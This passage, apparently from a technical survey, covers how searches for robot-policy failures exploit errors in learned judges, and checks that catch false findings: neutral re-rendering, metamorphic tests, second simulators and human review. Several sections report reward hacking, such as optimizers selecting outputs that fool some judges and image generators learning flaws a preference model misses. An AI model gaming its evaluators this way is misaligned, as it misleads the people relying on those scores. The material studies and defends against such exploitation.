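Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel judged 72.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel, of ten judges, is equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

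#### What happens under optimization

These figures describe judges on fixed collections of items. A search picks the items with the highest scores, where errors matter most. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the case in which a program draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors are roughly normal or have thinner tails, and σ² is the variance of one judge's error, the kept candidate's score is too high by an expected amount of at most

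$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

apart from any constant bias. Nine independent judges would cut this limit by two thirds compared with one judge. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 cut it by only a third. A larger search can use up even that. Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises the limit by 41%, so nine such judges with 1,000 scenes have nearly the same limit as one judge with 32.

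Afrin and Shihab also tried several scoring rules on real models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored the answers to select the best one for each problem. Using only the judge that had done best on separate problems gave 9 correct answers. Using the mean of all five scores gave 12, while using the minimum score or a score with a penalty for uncertainty gave 13 each. A perfect selector would have found 44. The differences between the rules are within the margin of error. Averaged over every possible panel, five judges selected correct answers more often than one judge by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel reduced inflated scores more clearly than it improved the choice of answers.

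Combining judges that measure different things helps somewhat more, but only with flaws that at least one of them can detect. In Hong, Kao and colleagues' *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an image generator trained on a score for human preference came to produce oversaturated colours, and one trained on an object detector produced simple, less attractive scenes. Training on both scores gave steadier results, but the generator produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward. When the preference model scored 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image that had such a flaw with one that didn't, it gave the unflawed image the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance.

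Hong and colleagues then built a judge for that one weakness by having a program refine a model's prompt on about 200 example images. The judge picked the sound image in 161 pairs. Adding it to the two rewards raised an independent rating of realism from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the rating for beauty from 0.60 to 0.52. This suggests that, for the bowl, a second judge that checks only whether a shadow covers the rim may be more useful than another general judge of success.

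### A penalty for uncertainty

When the judges disagree about a rollout, the search can give it a lower score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that such a penalty, the mean and the minimum all come from one formula. Written for the failure scores r of J judges, it is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

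For a very large β, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If three judges give failure scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70, the minimum is 0.30 and the formula with β = 0.5 gives 0.61. In training, this kind of caution lowers the scores of doubtful successes, but a search for failures needs to lower the scores of doubtful failures, as the formula does here.

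The penalty applies to scenes that fool some judges but not others. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of language-model training, an optimizer that maximizes the judges' mean score quickly finds outputs that fool only some of them.

Disagreement between judges is one of several measures of doubt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers rewards where human labellers disagree widely. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains robots in video generated by a neural network. It multiplies each reward by 1 − αH, where H estimates how badly the video has gone wrong and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Robo-Dopamine* has an optional check for a single judge, which estimates progress twice, by comparing the current images with the start and with the goal. If the two estimates differ widely, the program mostly ignores them. The main experiments do not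 test this check separately, so its benefit is unclear.

All of these fail when a judge is wrong and sure of it. The probabilities of 0.98 or more that Saurabh and colleagues measured leave little doubt to penalize. With several judges, Afrin and Shihab show exactly what disagreement leaves out. Let each judge's error be a shared part c plus an independent part u. The variance of the average error, and the expected disagreement D between the judges, are then

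$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The error that all the judges share does not affect their disagreement. No statistic can recover it from the scores alone, because adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, three judges could all give a failure score of 0.95 because the bowl is on the bare table, or because it is on the plate and a shadow over the rim misleads them.

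A penalty also steers the search away from scenes that are hard to judge, which are bound to include some of the policy's real failures.

### A second judge outside the search

The tester can use a second judge only to review the findings, rather than adding it to the score. The search then cannot select for errors that only the second judge makes. The tester can also record the second judge's verdicts in every round without passing them to the optimizer. If the first judge's failure count keeps rising and the second's does not, the search is probably exploiting the first judge's errors.

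Checking findings with a second judge also fails when the same shadow misleads both judges. With the numbers from the three-judge example, the second judge would confirm 87% of the first judge's false alarms in glare but only 80% of the real failures. A tester who relied on agreement would therefore trust the findings in glare more than those from the awkward placements.

Choosing a judge from another developer helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the errors of 21 judge configurations on product descriptions in online shops. The errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two held-out judges from different families, which had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, how good a search's results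 looked would depend on which judge the tester picked.

Giving a second judge different evidence probably matters more than using a different model. The original shadow cannot mislead a second judge that receives neutral images from another camera, whichever company trained that judge. Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend pairing a judge with a different kind of check, such as an exact test of the answer.

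Testers must also avoid using the second judge to make decisions about the search. If a tester tries ten search settings and keeps the one whose findings the second judge confirms most often, the optimizer's curse inflates the measured rate of agreement for that setting.

### Q-DEG and its archive of failures

Plain optimization has a further problem, which is that it can spend its whole budget on one kind of scene. Q-DEG, the search method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for many different failures. It builds on the CMA-ES search described earlier but scores the scenes differently:

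1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes of 25 numbers each, starting close to the benchmark's default scene.
2. The repair step makes each scene fit the instruction again. The program later subtracts the square of the distance between the proposed and repaired scenes from the score, which discourages invalid proposals.
3. The policy runs four times in each scene, and the zero rule sets the failure rate to zero if all four rollouts fail.
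4. The program reads the activity in the policy's network just before it outputs its first actions and condenses it to two numbers. These assign the scene to a cell in a grid of 100 by 100, called the archive.
5. The scene's score is its failure rate minus a threshold for that cell. The threshold starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each higher failure rate found there.
6. CMA-ES shifts towards the scenes with the best scores. When no scene in a batch scores above zero, it restarts from the scene with the highest failure rate in one of the occupied cells.

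The threshold steers the search away from familiar failures by lowering their scores. If every scene in a cell has a failure rate of 0.75, the first scores 0.75 and the eleventh scores 0.26.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the default scene and with plain CMA-ES, giving each method 3,200 rollouts per policy. They counted scenes in which the policy both failed and succeeded at least once. For all three policies, Q-DEG's scenes looked more varied than the other methods'. Plain CMA-ES found a similar number of scenes to Q-DEG overall, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG found more scenes on π0.5, the most robust policy.

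They then retrained each policy on its own successful rollouts from the scenes each method found. The table gives the average success rate over the default tasks and three held-out sets of difficult scenes, one from each method.

| Policy | Before retraining | Random sampling | Plain CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
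| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG has the highest average in every row, though on π0.5 its lead over plain CMA-ES is small. Because the simulator determined which rollouts succeeded, these results do not show whether any part of Q-DEG protects against a judge's errors.

#### The zero rule with an imperfect judge

Zhao and colleagues designed the zero rule to avoid infeasible scenes and ensure that each scene they kept had a successful rollout for retraining. The rule would also remove some false alarms. If a shadow makes the judge flag all four rollouts in a scene as failures, the scene scores zero.

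Less consistent errors get through. At the 61% flag rate of the glare scenes, and with independent verdicts, the judge flags all four rollouts only 14% of the time. For a scene with flag rate p, the average failure rate under the rule, before the program subtracts any threshold, is

$$p-p^4$$

This is highest at a flag rate of 63%, so the rule happens to suit the glare scenes almost perfectly. They average 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the awkward placements. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time and the judge makes no errors averages 0.24.

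The rule also discards scenes in which the policy really does fail every time. A tester who wants to keep the rule could save every scene it gives a score of zero in a separate list, and later try another controller in those scenes. Some will turn out to be infeasible and others will be repeatable false alarms, but the list will also contain the policy's worst failures.

#### What diversity protects against

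An archive limits how much of the final list one exploit can fill. Suppose a search ends with 200 occupied cells, 20 of which contain only glare scenes. If the tester takes one scene from each cell, glare scenes make up 10% of the list, even if the search used most of its rollouts on them. Under plain CMA-ES, they could have filled nearly all of the list. The rising thresholds also push the search out of the glare cells, leaving more rollouts for other scenes.

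The 20 glare findings are still false. The other cells can also produce false findings, because the highest-scoring scene in each cell is the one whose score is most likely to be too high. For example, if a cell contains a real weakness that the judge flags half the time and a misleading shadow that it flags three-quarters of the time, a tester who takes the top scene will select the shadow.

The protection also depends on how the archive divides the scenes. Q-DEG's cells reflect how the policy reacts to its first images, and that reaction changes with the positions of the bowl and the camera as well as with the lamp. One kind of shadow could therefore turn up in dozens of cells and look like dozens of separate weaknesses. Cells based on the lamp's height and brightness would confine it to a few cells, but they would also group together failures that share only the lighting.

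## Checking findings in simulation

Even a well-designed search returns some false findings, so a tester has to check each finding before using it to retrain the policy. Simulation makes this easier because a program can save every position in a rollout, then render the rollout again or change one condition and rerun it. The table lists seven checks, ordered roughly from least to most time, counting both the tester's time and computing time.

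| Check | Extra work for each finding | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdict | one more call to the judge | random errors by the judge |
| Repeat the rollout | a new simulation run | how often the policy fails in this scenario |
| Read the simulator state | a state check, or a look at the log | where objects ended up, and simulator faults |
| Neutral re-rendering | one more rendering pass and verdict | judge errors caused by light or camera |
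| Restore conditions one at a time | a rendering or a run for each condition | which condition produces the verdict |
| Run a reference policy | runs with a second controller | whether the task is possible |
| Use a second simulator | rebuilding the scene in other software | failures that depend on one simulator |

The order isn't strict. If the task already has a state check, applying it costs almost nothing, and the tester should start there.

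### Repeating the verdict and the rollout

Judging 200 findings a second time costs $6 and takes about 23 minutes, at three cents and seven seconds per verdict. The second verdict catches the judge's random errors, but a shadow that caused an error the first time will probably cause it again, so a repeated flag is only weak evidence that the failure is real.

Repeating the rollout shows how often the policy fails in the scenario. Suppose a policy fails at random in 10% of rollouts, wherever the bowl is. A search that tries 1,000 scenarios once each will find about 100 real failures, but only about ten of those scenarios will fail again on a second run. The judge was right about all 100 failures, but they don't show which bowl positions are hard, so a search that moves towards those scenarios is responding only to chance.

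Fixing the random seed doesn't always make a rollout repeatable. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes four levels of reproducibility. At the strictest level, every bit of every image and action is the same. At the second, each episode has the same outcome, and at the third, only the overall success rate is the same. At the loosest, results agree only within the uncertainty of a limited number of rollouts. The paper bases its own claims on the loosest level because different processors can produce slightly different numbers.

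*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a policy's published results with the official model files, seeds and installation script. On three tasks, the new scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The researchers suspect that small differences in lighting, shadows and object appearance between runs were responsible, but did not isolate the cause. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the scenes were identical and only the policy's sampling noise varied, yet the average success rate still fluctuated by about 2–3% over ten repetitions. Results for a single scenario can vary much more than this average.

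Testers of cars and drones have the same problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially unstable. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many failures that a search found in Baidu's Apollo driving software were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic.

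*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports how many drone findings were confirmed by repeated simulation. The researchers simulated each finding three times in a high-fidelity simulator and averaged the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle. This confirmed 58 of 60 findings from their own test generator, but only 40 of 60 and 43 of 56 from two others. A third of one generator's findings were therefore not confirmed, although no learned judge was involved.

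A scenario that fails only some of the time can still expose a real weakness in the policy, as when the bowl lands on the plate's rim and slides off in half the runs. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a drone search that favours obstacle layouts in which repeated flights take different paths. The tester should therefore record a failure rate for each finding rather than discard those that do not fail every time. Even ten repeats without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the true failure rate. The tester also needs a state check or neutral images to judge the repeats, because the misleading shadow will appear again.

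### Reading the simulator state

Even without a complete state check, the simulator's record can settle specific questions. In the dim bowl scene, the log might show that the gripper is open and the bowl is touching the plate, 1 cm from the plate's centre. The judge's claim that the bowl is on the bare table would then be wrong.

But when the state check reports success and the judge reports failure, the judge may be right. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that require memory, counts an episode as a success if the goal condition held at any step. Under that rule, a robot that put the bowl on the plate and then knocked it to the floor while withdrawing would pass. A check that reads only the bowl's position would also pass a rollout in which the arm spilled a drink or cracked the plate. A tester who automatically rejected every finding on which the two disagreed would miss these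 real failures.

A safer rule is to compare the record with the judge's specific complaint. The contact log can refute "the bowl missed the plate", so the tester can reject that finding. It can't confirm or refute "the cup fell over", so a person should review that finding. If the judge outputs only a verdict, the tester has to ask for its reason in a separate call, and that reason may be unreliable. The tester should also consider what the simulator can represent. A simulator that models only rigid objects can't produce a spill or a crack, but it can still show a cup tipping over.

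Some evaluators give the judge the state record as well as the images. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the video frames and the positions of the robot and objects, then scores the progress in each frame. The rollout's score is the average over the last 30% of frames. The positions could correct the judge when a shadow misleads it, but its verdict then depends partly on the state record, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct.

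### Neutral re-rendering

Where the state record leaves the question open, the tester can show the judge the same events under better conditions:

1. During the rollout, save the simulator's full state at every frame that the judge will see.
2. Load each saved state without advancing the physics or running the policy.
3. Draw it with the standard lamp, camera and textures.
4. Give the new frames to the judge with the original prompt.

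In the example, the shadow disappears, the judge sees the bowl on the plate, and the verdict changes to success.

The robot's motion has to stay exactly as recorded because the odd light may have caused a real failure. Suppose the dim lamp spoiled the policy's own images, and the policy set the bowl down beside the plate. If the tester ran the policy again in good light, it would probably succeed, and the tester would dismiss a real failure as a false alarm. Re-rendering the recorded motion in good light leaves the bowl beside the plate and makes the failure easier to see.

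How likely this is depends on the policy and on what the search changed. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, policies kept a success rate of 90–100% under strong shadows, shifts in colour temperature and 500-fold changes in brightness, but were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera. For such a policy, a failure reported only under unusual lighting is more likely to be a false alarm than one reported after the wrist camera moved. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that odd images also changed how robots moved in successful runs, so a new run in good light would not show the judge the same motion.

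Loading the saved states is safer than replaying the robot's recorded commands, because replay can change the outcome. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses command replay to copy real trials into a simulator, and found that a slight error in an object's starting pose can alter the timing of the gripper's contact with it and turn a success into a failure. Its program therefore tries up to eight nearby starting poses and stops when one leads to success. This is reasonable when the real trial is known to have succeeded, but in checking a reported failure it could replace the failed motion with a successful one.

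### The two-by-two test

Neutral re-rendering tests whether the original motion failed. To find out how the odd light affected the policy and the judge, the tester also reruns the policy with ordinary light in its camera images and the bowl and plate in the same positions. The program then renders both recorded motions for the judge, each in odd light and in ordinary light.

| | Judge sees odd light | Judge sees ordinary light |
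|---|---|---|
| **Policy saw odd light** | the original finding | neutral re-rendering |
| **Policy saw ordinary light** | new motion, odd view | new motion, ordinary view |

The original finding is always a reported failure, so the other three verdicts can combine in eight ways. The interpretations below assume that the judge is right whenever it sees ordinary light.

| Original motion, ordinary view | New motion, odd view | New motion, ordinary view | Interpretation for the bowl |
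|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | success | False alarm. The bowl was on the plate both times, and the shadow misled the judge both times. |
| success | success | success | False alarm that depended on the first motion too. The arm may have stopped where its shadow fell across the rim, or the judge made a random error. |
| success | failure | failure | The original finding is a false alarm, but the policy missed the plate in ordinary light, which is a separate real failure. |
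| success | success | failure | The original finding is a false alarm. The policy missed the plate in the new run, and odd light hid this from the judge. |
| failure | success | success | Real failure, probably caused by the light. The judge read the dim images correctly. |
| failure | failure | success | Real failure, probably caused by the light. The judge also raises false alarms in this light. |
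| failure | failure | failure | The policy fails in either light. The bowl may be in a difficult position, or the task may be impossible. |
| failure | success | failure | The policy fails in either light, and the judge missed the second failure in the dim view. |

The first column alone shows whether the original finding is real, and the other two help explain it. If the arm blocks the ordinary camera, though, the assumption behind the table fails and a success can look like a real failure. A second ordinary camera helps in that case.

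Because policies can behave randomly, one pair of runs may mislead. Suppose a tester makes ten runs in odd light and ten in ordinary light, then shows the judge every run in both lights. When the odd-light runs are shown in odd light, the judge flags nine as failures. When the same runs are shown in ordinary light, it flags only three of the ten, all among those nine. It flags eight of the ordinary-light runs when they are shown in odd light and one when they are shown in ordinary light. So three of the nine original flags are real failures and six are false alarms.

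The six changed verdicts all went from failure to success, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. This is fairly good evidence that the light misleads the judge. The policy actually failed in three of ten runs in odd light and one of ten in ordinary light. With so few runs, that difference is too small to show that the light harms the policy.

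### Re-rendered rewards in robot training

Luo and colleagues also load saved states and re-render them for the reward described under search designs. They reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting pose, so an upper drawer that the robot wrongly opened looks untouched.

Before training, this lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In the stacking arrangement with the near-red decoy, the average score for wrong-object stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01, and the average for successes stayed at 0.55. After training in the drawer task, wrong-object failures were about as frequent as when the reward was the simulator's measure of task completion.

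To test whether the reset mattered, the researchers also trained policies on frames redrawn with every object left in place. In stacking, the starting policy produced 26 wrong-object stacks in 128 trials. Three training runs without the reset ended with 91, 88 and 47, and three runs with it ended with none. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512 without the reset, compared with 72 to 92 in the three runs with it.

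The control shows that rendering the same scene again does not by itself correct a judge's error. The new images have to remove whatever caused the error. Luo and colleagues changed the contents of the scene because the movement of the wrong object had caused the error. When glare from a lamp causes a false alarm, the tester changes only the light.

The reset shows the judge a scene that never existed, which is useful when a reward should ignore irrelevant objects. But if the robot knocked over a cup while putting the bowl on the plate, the reset would stand the cup up again, because the instruction does not name it, and hide a real failure. When checking findings, neutral re-rendering therefore has to leave every object where the robot left it.

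### Metamorphic testing

Neutral re-rendering relies on the principle that a verdict about what the robot did should not depend on the lighting. Software testers call this kind of rule a *metamorphic relation*, which states how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. Checking the relation can expose an error even when nobody knows the correct output.

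Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, published in February 2026, applied this idea to robot policies. They used five relations:

- replacing the verb with a synonym should leave the robot's path nearly the same;
- so should adding an object away from the target;
- so should a small change in brightness;
- negating the instruction ("don't pick the apple") should change the path substantially;
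- moving the target should shift the path by a roughly proportional amount.

They started with 1,864 rollouts, from five policies on four tasks, that had passed a state check. Applying each relation to each rollout gave 9,320 pairs of runs. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the largest gap between two points that travel along the two paths, one on each, from start to finish without turning back, when their speeds are chosen to keep that gap as small as possible. For the first three relations, a distance above a threshold counts as a violation. They also applied the state checks to the changed runs.

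| Threshold | Only the state check reports a failure | Only the relation is violated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

Of the changed runs, 4,295 failed the state checks. At the middle threshold, 59% of these also violated a relation, but so did 40% of the runs that passed. A violation is therefore a weak sign that the task failed. The number of violations also depends heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers set near the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of distances in a preliminary analysis. At these thresholds, about 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs violated a relation, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that the percentiles imply.

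The more useful result is that the two methods tended to catch different kinds of failure. Two experts watched videos of 192 reported failures, half from each method. The state checks mostly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. They often passed runs with unstable grasps, minor collisions or needlessly long movements, which the metamorphic relations were better at exposing. This supports reviewing disagreements between a video judge and a state check, because the judge may notice the same kinds of problem as the metamorphic relations. However, Valle and colleagues point out that violating a relation indicates only a potential fault. For example, a robot may violate one by taking a different but equally good route to the bowl.

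#### The same test for a judge

A judge's verdict should stay the same if only the light, background or camera changes and the outcome remains visible. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) describes a similar requirement, that a success detector should stay accurate under such changes, and examines it with a robot arm inserting and removing gears.

This test does not require known successes. Suppose a tester draws many unlabelled rollouts in two ways. Let v be the share whose verdict changes, and let e₁ and e₂ be the judge's error rates in the two views. Each rollout has only one true outcome, so whenever the verdict changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. Hence

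$$e_1+e_2\ge v$$

If 30% of the verdicts change between the two views, the judge is wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over both views. The actual rate may be much higher, because the judge can also make the same mistake in both views. For example, a judge that always reports failure would never change its verdict.

Showing the judge more views of the same end state can reveal more of its errors. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a data set in which a simulator renders every end state from four cameras, so any disagreement among the four verdicts means at least one is wrong. The data set's two lighting presets are less suitable for this check because each applies to a different half of the scenes.

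### Restoring conditions one at a time

Once neutral re-rendering has changed a verdict, the tester may want to know which conditions were responsible. The program can restore each condition in the odd scene to its ordinary value in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and rerun the judge. In the bowl example, the shadow appears only when the lamp is weak, low and on the left. Restoring any one of these conditions removes the shadow, so this method identifies all three. Starting from an ordinary scene and changing one condition at a time would reveal none of them.

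The method can fail when the verdict has two independent causes. If the shadow hides the rim and the camera is so low that the bowl hides the rest of the plate, restoring either condition alone may leave the verdict unchanged. The tester then has to restore groups of conditions. *Delta debugging*, a standard method for finding a small set of changes that still produces a failure, does this systematically. In the search by Zhao and colleagues, 25 numbers describe a scene, so restoring each separately takes 25 tests. If only one number is responsible, repeatedly halving the candidates takes about five.

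This process can go wrong when the same test gives different results on different runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies the problem in an elevator dispatcher and a simulated mobile robot. The robot's results could vary because of the physics engine, rounding, image processing, the controller's response time and communication delays. If each of five tests has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, all five are right only 59% of the time. Running each test three times independently and taking the majority result raises this to 87%.

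To find out what caused the judge's error, the tester can avoid most of these variations by working with the recorded motion, since neither the physics nor the policy runs again. Finding out what made the policy fail requires new rollouts for each change.

### Running a reference policy

If the policy still fails in ordinary light, the task may be impossible in that scene. Zhao and colleagues repair invalid scenes during the search and lower those scenes' scores, but objects in a repaired scene can still be out of the robot's reach. In *RoboLab*, the robot was most likely to succeed when objects were about half a metre from its base, probably because of its reach.

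The tester may already have evidence that the scenario is feasible. One real success among the repeated rollouts proves it, and a success in the ordinary-light run of the two-by-two test shows that the arm can do the task with the objects in those positions. Otherwise, the tester can run a scripted controller that knows every position, and then a different learned policy that receives the same odd images as the policy being tested. If the second policy succeeds, the images contained enough information to do the task. If the scripted controller succeeds but no learned policy does, a person should look at the images and decide whether the plate is visible.

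A reference policy's failure is weak evidence that a scene is unsolvable unless the policy usually succeeds in similar scenes. Even then, the scene may only need a different grasp. Keeping only scenes the policy can solve also favours easy ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates industrial robot tasks, raises a related concern that repeated checking and revision may favour easily verified layouts and so reduce variety, though nobody has measured this effect there. Testers should therefore put scenes the reference policy cannot solve on a separate list for review.

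### Using a second simulator

A failure may also come from the way one simulator models friction, contact or images. The best evidence for this comes from driving. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three curves on which the same lane-keeping system left its lane in two simulators but not in a third.

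The search method MultiSim runs each road in two simulators at once. It favours roads where the car strays far from the centre of the lane in both simulators and the two results are similar. To check the findings, its developers ran a sample of the failing roads five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that combined separate searches and 47% for searches in one simulator.

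The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the single-simulator findings had to be confirmed in two unused simulators and MultiSim's in only one. The results also varied with the choice of simulators. One pair reached 99% and 98% validity for two of the driving systems but only 25% for the third. For the first system, the best single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as the best pair, but it also found more invalid ones. When checking takes little compute, a tester may therefore do just as well by searching in one simulator and testing the findings in another.

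The second simulator can also be a simpler, faster one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, compared simplified driving simulators with detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The simple and detailed simulators agreed on whether the car failed in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. A search that uses only the simple simulator wastes runs on similar scenarios when it finds a failure that does not occur in the detailed one, and it abandons a promising region when the simple simulator misses a failure. A judge's false alarms and misses have the same effects.

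In an emergency-braking test, a search in the simple simulator tried 663 scenarios on average and found only 17 failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. A search in the detailed simulator tried 360 scenarios in the same time and found 76 failures. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict where the two simulators will agree, then uses the simple one there and the detailed one elsewhere. It found 247 failures. Its predictions were sometimes wrong, and when the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

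The differences between simulators could be larger for robot manipulation, since small changes in contact can determine whether a grasp holds. However, a second simulator does not test the judge. If the tester also copies the dim lamp, the same shadow may mislead the judge again, so the rollouts in the second simulator also need neutral images or a state check.

Disagreement between simulators also doesn't prove that a finding is false. Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure that all their simulators reproduce as a true defect and one that only some reproduce as invalid. But if the bowl slips from the gripper only in the simulator with the more accurate friction model, it may well slip on the real arm too. A few trials on the real arm would be a better test than a third simulator.

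## Human review and the share of findings that are real

Some findings remain unresolved after every check in simulation, and a person has to decide whether they are real. No state check covers "set the bowl down gently", neutral images can still leave the result unclear, and tests on a real robot provide no exact record of where the objects are. Because human review is slow and expensive, a tester with hundreds of findings usually has people review a sample and uses the results to estimate how many of all the findings are real.

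### Reviewing a finding

Reviewers need written success criteria before they watch anything. Otherwise each reviewer decides separately whether a bowl leaning on a plate's rim counts as "on the plate". *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets such criteria for a humanoid robot that collects clothes. Clothing may hang over the rim of the basket if the basket supports it, but the attempt fails if the robot's hand is still holding it up. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a system for managing data from successive versions of a robot policy, fixed its criteria before any rollouts were scored. It found that vague or wrong criteria made reviews worse and sent more rollouts to review.

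A reviewer who knows the judge reported a failure is likely to look for one. RoboLineage's experts saw the video and the robot's logs but not the system's decision. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a method for scoring generated robot videos, withheld its automatic results from reviewers for the same reason. Reviewers can still guess the judge's decision if every video they see is a reported failure, so a tester can mix in rollouts that the judge passed and keep the proportion secret. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) took this precaution when comparing real and generated videos by shuffling them, removing the source from the file names and not telling annotators how many came from each source.

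The reviewer should also see more than the judge saw, since a shadow that misleads a model may mislead a person too. On a real robot, any extra camera has to be in place before the trial. Physical measurements can settle some questions that video can't. A scale under the plate shows whether the plate carries the bowl's weight, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist records a hard landing. After an assembly task, an operator can tug on the peg to see if it is seated.

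Some cases will stay unclear, as about a third of Chen's online videos did. Reviewers need an "undecidable" label for these cases, or their guesses will be counted as facts. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of FailBench by hand and replaced any recording whose label was wrong or ambiguous. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a tester who replaced ambiguous findings would hide some of the uncertainty.

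A second reviewer matters most when few findings are real. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 5% of real findings and 5% of false ones, and only 6.6% of the findings are real, as in the glare scenes. The reviewer will confirm about 11% of the findings, and more than 40% of those confirmations will be wrong. The second reviewer should therefore watch every finding the first confirms, as well as the difficult ones. If the two make independent errors, 96% of the findings that both confirm will be real.

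Human reviewers disagree often enough that it is worth planning for. In *R2S-Eval*, three annotators compared pairs of rollouts without knowing which policies had produced them, and all three agreed on about 80% of the pairs. Choosing the better of two rollouts is often harder than spotting a failure, so reviewers may disagree less about failures. *RobotArena ∞* reports that annotators became more accurate when they had to write down their reasons.

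### How robot evaluations label outcomes

People still judge the outcome in most recent evaluations on real robots. Navasardyan and colleagues describe three arrangements. In ArmnetBench, an operator beside the robot grades each rollout as a success, suboptimal or a failure. In ManipulationNet, a central committee verifies every submitted performance. In RoboArena, people at seven institutions compare two policies without knowing which is which. Comparisons like RoboArena's rank policies well, but they don't establish whether a particular rollout failed, which a tester needs to know about a finding.

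*The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots imitate demonstrations, uses both automatic checks and human verdicts in simulation, so that each can be checked against the other. On real hardware it uses only human verdicts. Reviewers may answer "partial", which does not count as a success. In a scenario search, whether a bowl left half on the plate is a real failure also depends on how the criteria treat partial success, so the tester should record such cases separately.

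For each object, Tseng and colleagues asked separately, yes or no, whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly. They named each failure after the first step that went wrong. Such labels help a tester group findings by cause.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the work by having two vision-language models label each outcome first. The models agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and an expert decided the rest. The researchers also audited a random sample of the agreed cases, and the models' label matched a human's in 97% of them. The audit is needed because two models can make the same mistake, and such mistakes could be much more common among findings that a search selected for their high failure scores.

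### Findings in generated video

Some testers replace the simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy acts on the predicted images as if they came from a camera. A world model needs no hand-built objects or physics, but it usually provides no reliable record of object positions and contacts. More seriously, the video can show something impossible. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, includes an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. If such an object landed on the plate and blocked the bowl, a reviewer could correctly report that the robot in the video failed, but that failure would not be evidence of how a real robot would perform.

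*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying robot behaviour, therefore asks for separate judgments on a generated rollout's task and its video fidelity. It describes a four-level rating that combines the two. Separate labels are more useful for checking findings, because a low combined rating could mean either a failing policy or a broken video.

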